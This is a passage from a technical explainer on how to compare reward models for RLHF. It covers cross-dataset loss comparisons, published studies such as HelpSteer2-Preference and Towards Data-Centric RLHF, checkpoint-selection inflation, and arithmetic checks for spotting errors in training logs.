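Only losses within a row are comparable, because each row has its own noise floor. A's loss is 0.03 lower than B's on A's own set and 0.02 higher on B's set. Let q be A's true lead and h the advantage of testing on familiar data, assumed to be the same for both models. Then q + h = 0.03 and q − h = −0.02, which gives q = 0.005 and h = 0.025. Most of the difference on these two sets therefore comes from familiarity. A's loss is also lower on the neutral set, by 0.02.

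Wang and colleagues used this design to choose the training data for WorldPM. They trained models on pairs from StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2 and tested each model on the other sources. In their chart of the results, they scaled the colours separately for each test source because some sources were harder than others. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on 800,000 pairs from each of the three forums and measured accuracy on outside benchmarks:

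| Training data | LMArena, human votes | LMArena, correctness | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

StackExchange leads on every benchmark, so it was easy to choose. Whether Reddit or Quora ranks higher depends on the test. Reddit leads Quora by 8 points on RewardBench but trails it by 5 on LMArena's human votes. A developer should therefore choose the neutral test set before seeing any results, preferably one with prompts close to the policy's intended use.

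### Testing the reward models on a policy

Best-of-n sampling is the final test that takes the least work, because both reward models can score the same saved answers. Suppose a policy generates 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and both reward models score the same answer highest for 200 of the prompts. People only need to compare the two top-scoring answers for each of the other 300 prompts, without knowing which model scored which answer highest.

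The choice of judge can change the result. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers per prompt and used successive checkpoints of their 72-billion-parameter model to choose among them. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the best checkpoint had been trained on 0.6 million pairs. On another benchmark, Arena Hard, results improved until about 10 million. Both use a language model as the judge, but only Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers, and AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores closely followed the length of the answers.

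If the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, a small run with each reward model is more informative. Both runs need the same starting policy, prompts and seeds, and their scores need a common scale. A better reward model may still make little difference. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved a 13-billion-parameter policy's results on some benchmarks but not others.

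### Two published comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares two ways of training a reward model. Regression models learn to predict the rating of a single answer, while Bradley-Terry models learn from preferences between pairs of answers. Developers had usually tested the two on different data, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected preferences for the prompts and answers in HelpSteer2, which already had ratings. They started every run from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, used batches of 128 and tried the same three learning rates.

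The best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry models scored as follows:

| Loss formula | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by preference strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When both start from Llama, regression scores 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry formula scores 92.7, and the researchers conclude that the two are about equally good. If RewardBench's items are independent, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the data support that conclusion but couldn't detect a small difference. The weighted formula beats the plain one by 1.2 points, or about 1.5 standard errors without pairing. This lead is more convincing because it appears in both columns, though both use the same test items.

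The runs still differed in training length and data. The regression models trained for two epochs and the Bradley-Terry models for one, because a second epoch made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare each method at its best. The researchers also left out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference, so the pairwise data covered only 7,118 of about 10,000 prompts.

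The choice of checkpoint is a more serious weakness. For each run, the researchers used RewardBench to test the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported the highest score. With three learning rates, that allows up to 12 attempts. The best of 12 equally good models with independent errors of 0.5 points would score about 0.8 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the models are tested on the same items and so share many of their errors. The inflation partly cancels in comparisons between methods that had the same number of attempts, but not in comparisons with models from elsewhere.

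Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, instead kept the recipe the same and varied the data. They trained reward models on four public datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They used the same four base models for each dataset, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the same limit of 512 tokens per example. They varied the number of training pairs and measured accuracy on each dataset's own held-out pairs and on RewardBench.

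No dataset was best overall. UltraFeedback led on chat, HH on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. On safety, 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave better results than 140,000 HH pairs. Training on more of a dataset usually raised accuracy on its own held-out pairs, but often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. Held-out accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to choose among the datasets.

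One of the base models, Llama 2 7B Chat, had already gone through RLHF using part of HH. That could favour HH or reduce what the model still had to learn from it. Shen and colleagues found similar patterns with the other base models, so this is a smaller concern.

They also flipped 30% of the training labels and found that the models kept between 79% and 95% of their highest accuracy. These percentages make the damage look smaller than it is, because chance level is 50%. A model that drops from 66% to 52% keeps 79% of its accuracy but has lost almost everything it learned. The flipped labels also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the model trained on worse labels would have looked better by calibration error alone.

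### When only the logs survive

When the checkpoints are gone and only the logs remain, a developer can still compare the two runs' training losses in the first epoch after equal numbers of pairs, if both runs used the same data, loss formula and averaging. A lower curve shows that one run was fitting the data faster, but not that its final model would have been better on other prompts or in reinforcement learning.

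The first loss value in a log can help identify an undocumented loss formula, because a new reward model usually starts near chance level. A value near 0.69 fits the plain pairwise loss, and one near 1.39 fits a choice among four answers. A value near 2.77 could mean that the program added up the losses from four micro-batches without dividing by four. This check fails if the run started from an existing reward model.

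Two inequalities can reveal other errors. A pair in the wrong order has a plain Bradley-Terry loss of at least 0.693, so

loss ≥ 0.693 × (1 − accuracy)

A log with an accuracy of 60% and a loss of 0.20 must contain a mistake or use another formula, since the lowest possible loss is 0.277. The loss curve is also convex, which means that the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average score difference:

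loss ≥ ln(1 + e^(−margin))

With a margin of 0.5, the loss must be at least 0.474. Both rules apply only if the figures describe the same pairs.

Held-out accuracies from the same test set are comparable, but without item-level results the developer can't run a paired test. A scored 76.5% and B scored 75.0% on 2,000 pairs, so A made 470 errors and B made 500. If B also made all of A's errors, the models would differ on only 30 pairs and the gap would be 30/√30, or 5.5 standard errors. If they never failed on the same pair, they would differ on 970 pairs and the gap would be 1.0 standard errors. The totals alone can't show whether A's lead is strong evidence of a real difference or probably due to chance.

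If the logs contain only losses on different datasets, as they originally did for Runs A and B, they can't show which model is better. Even if the developer knew both noise floors, the losses would only show how well each model had learned its own dataset.
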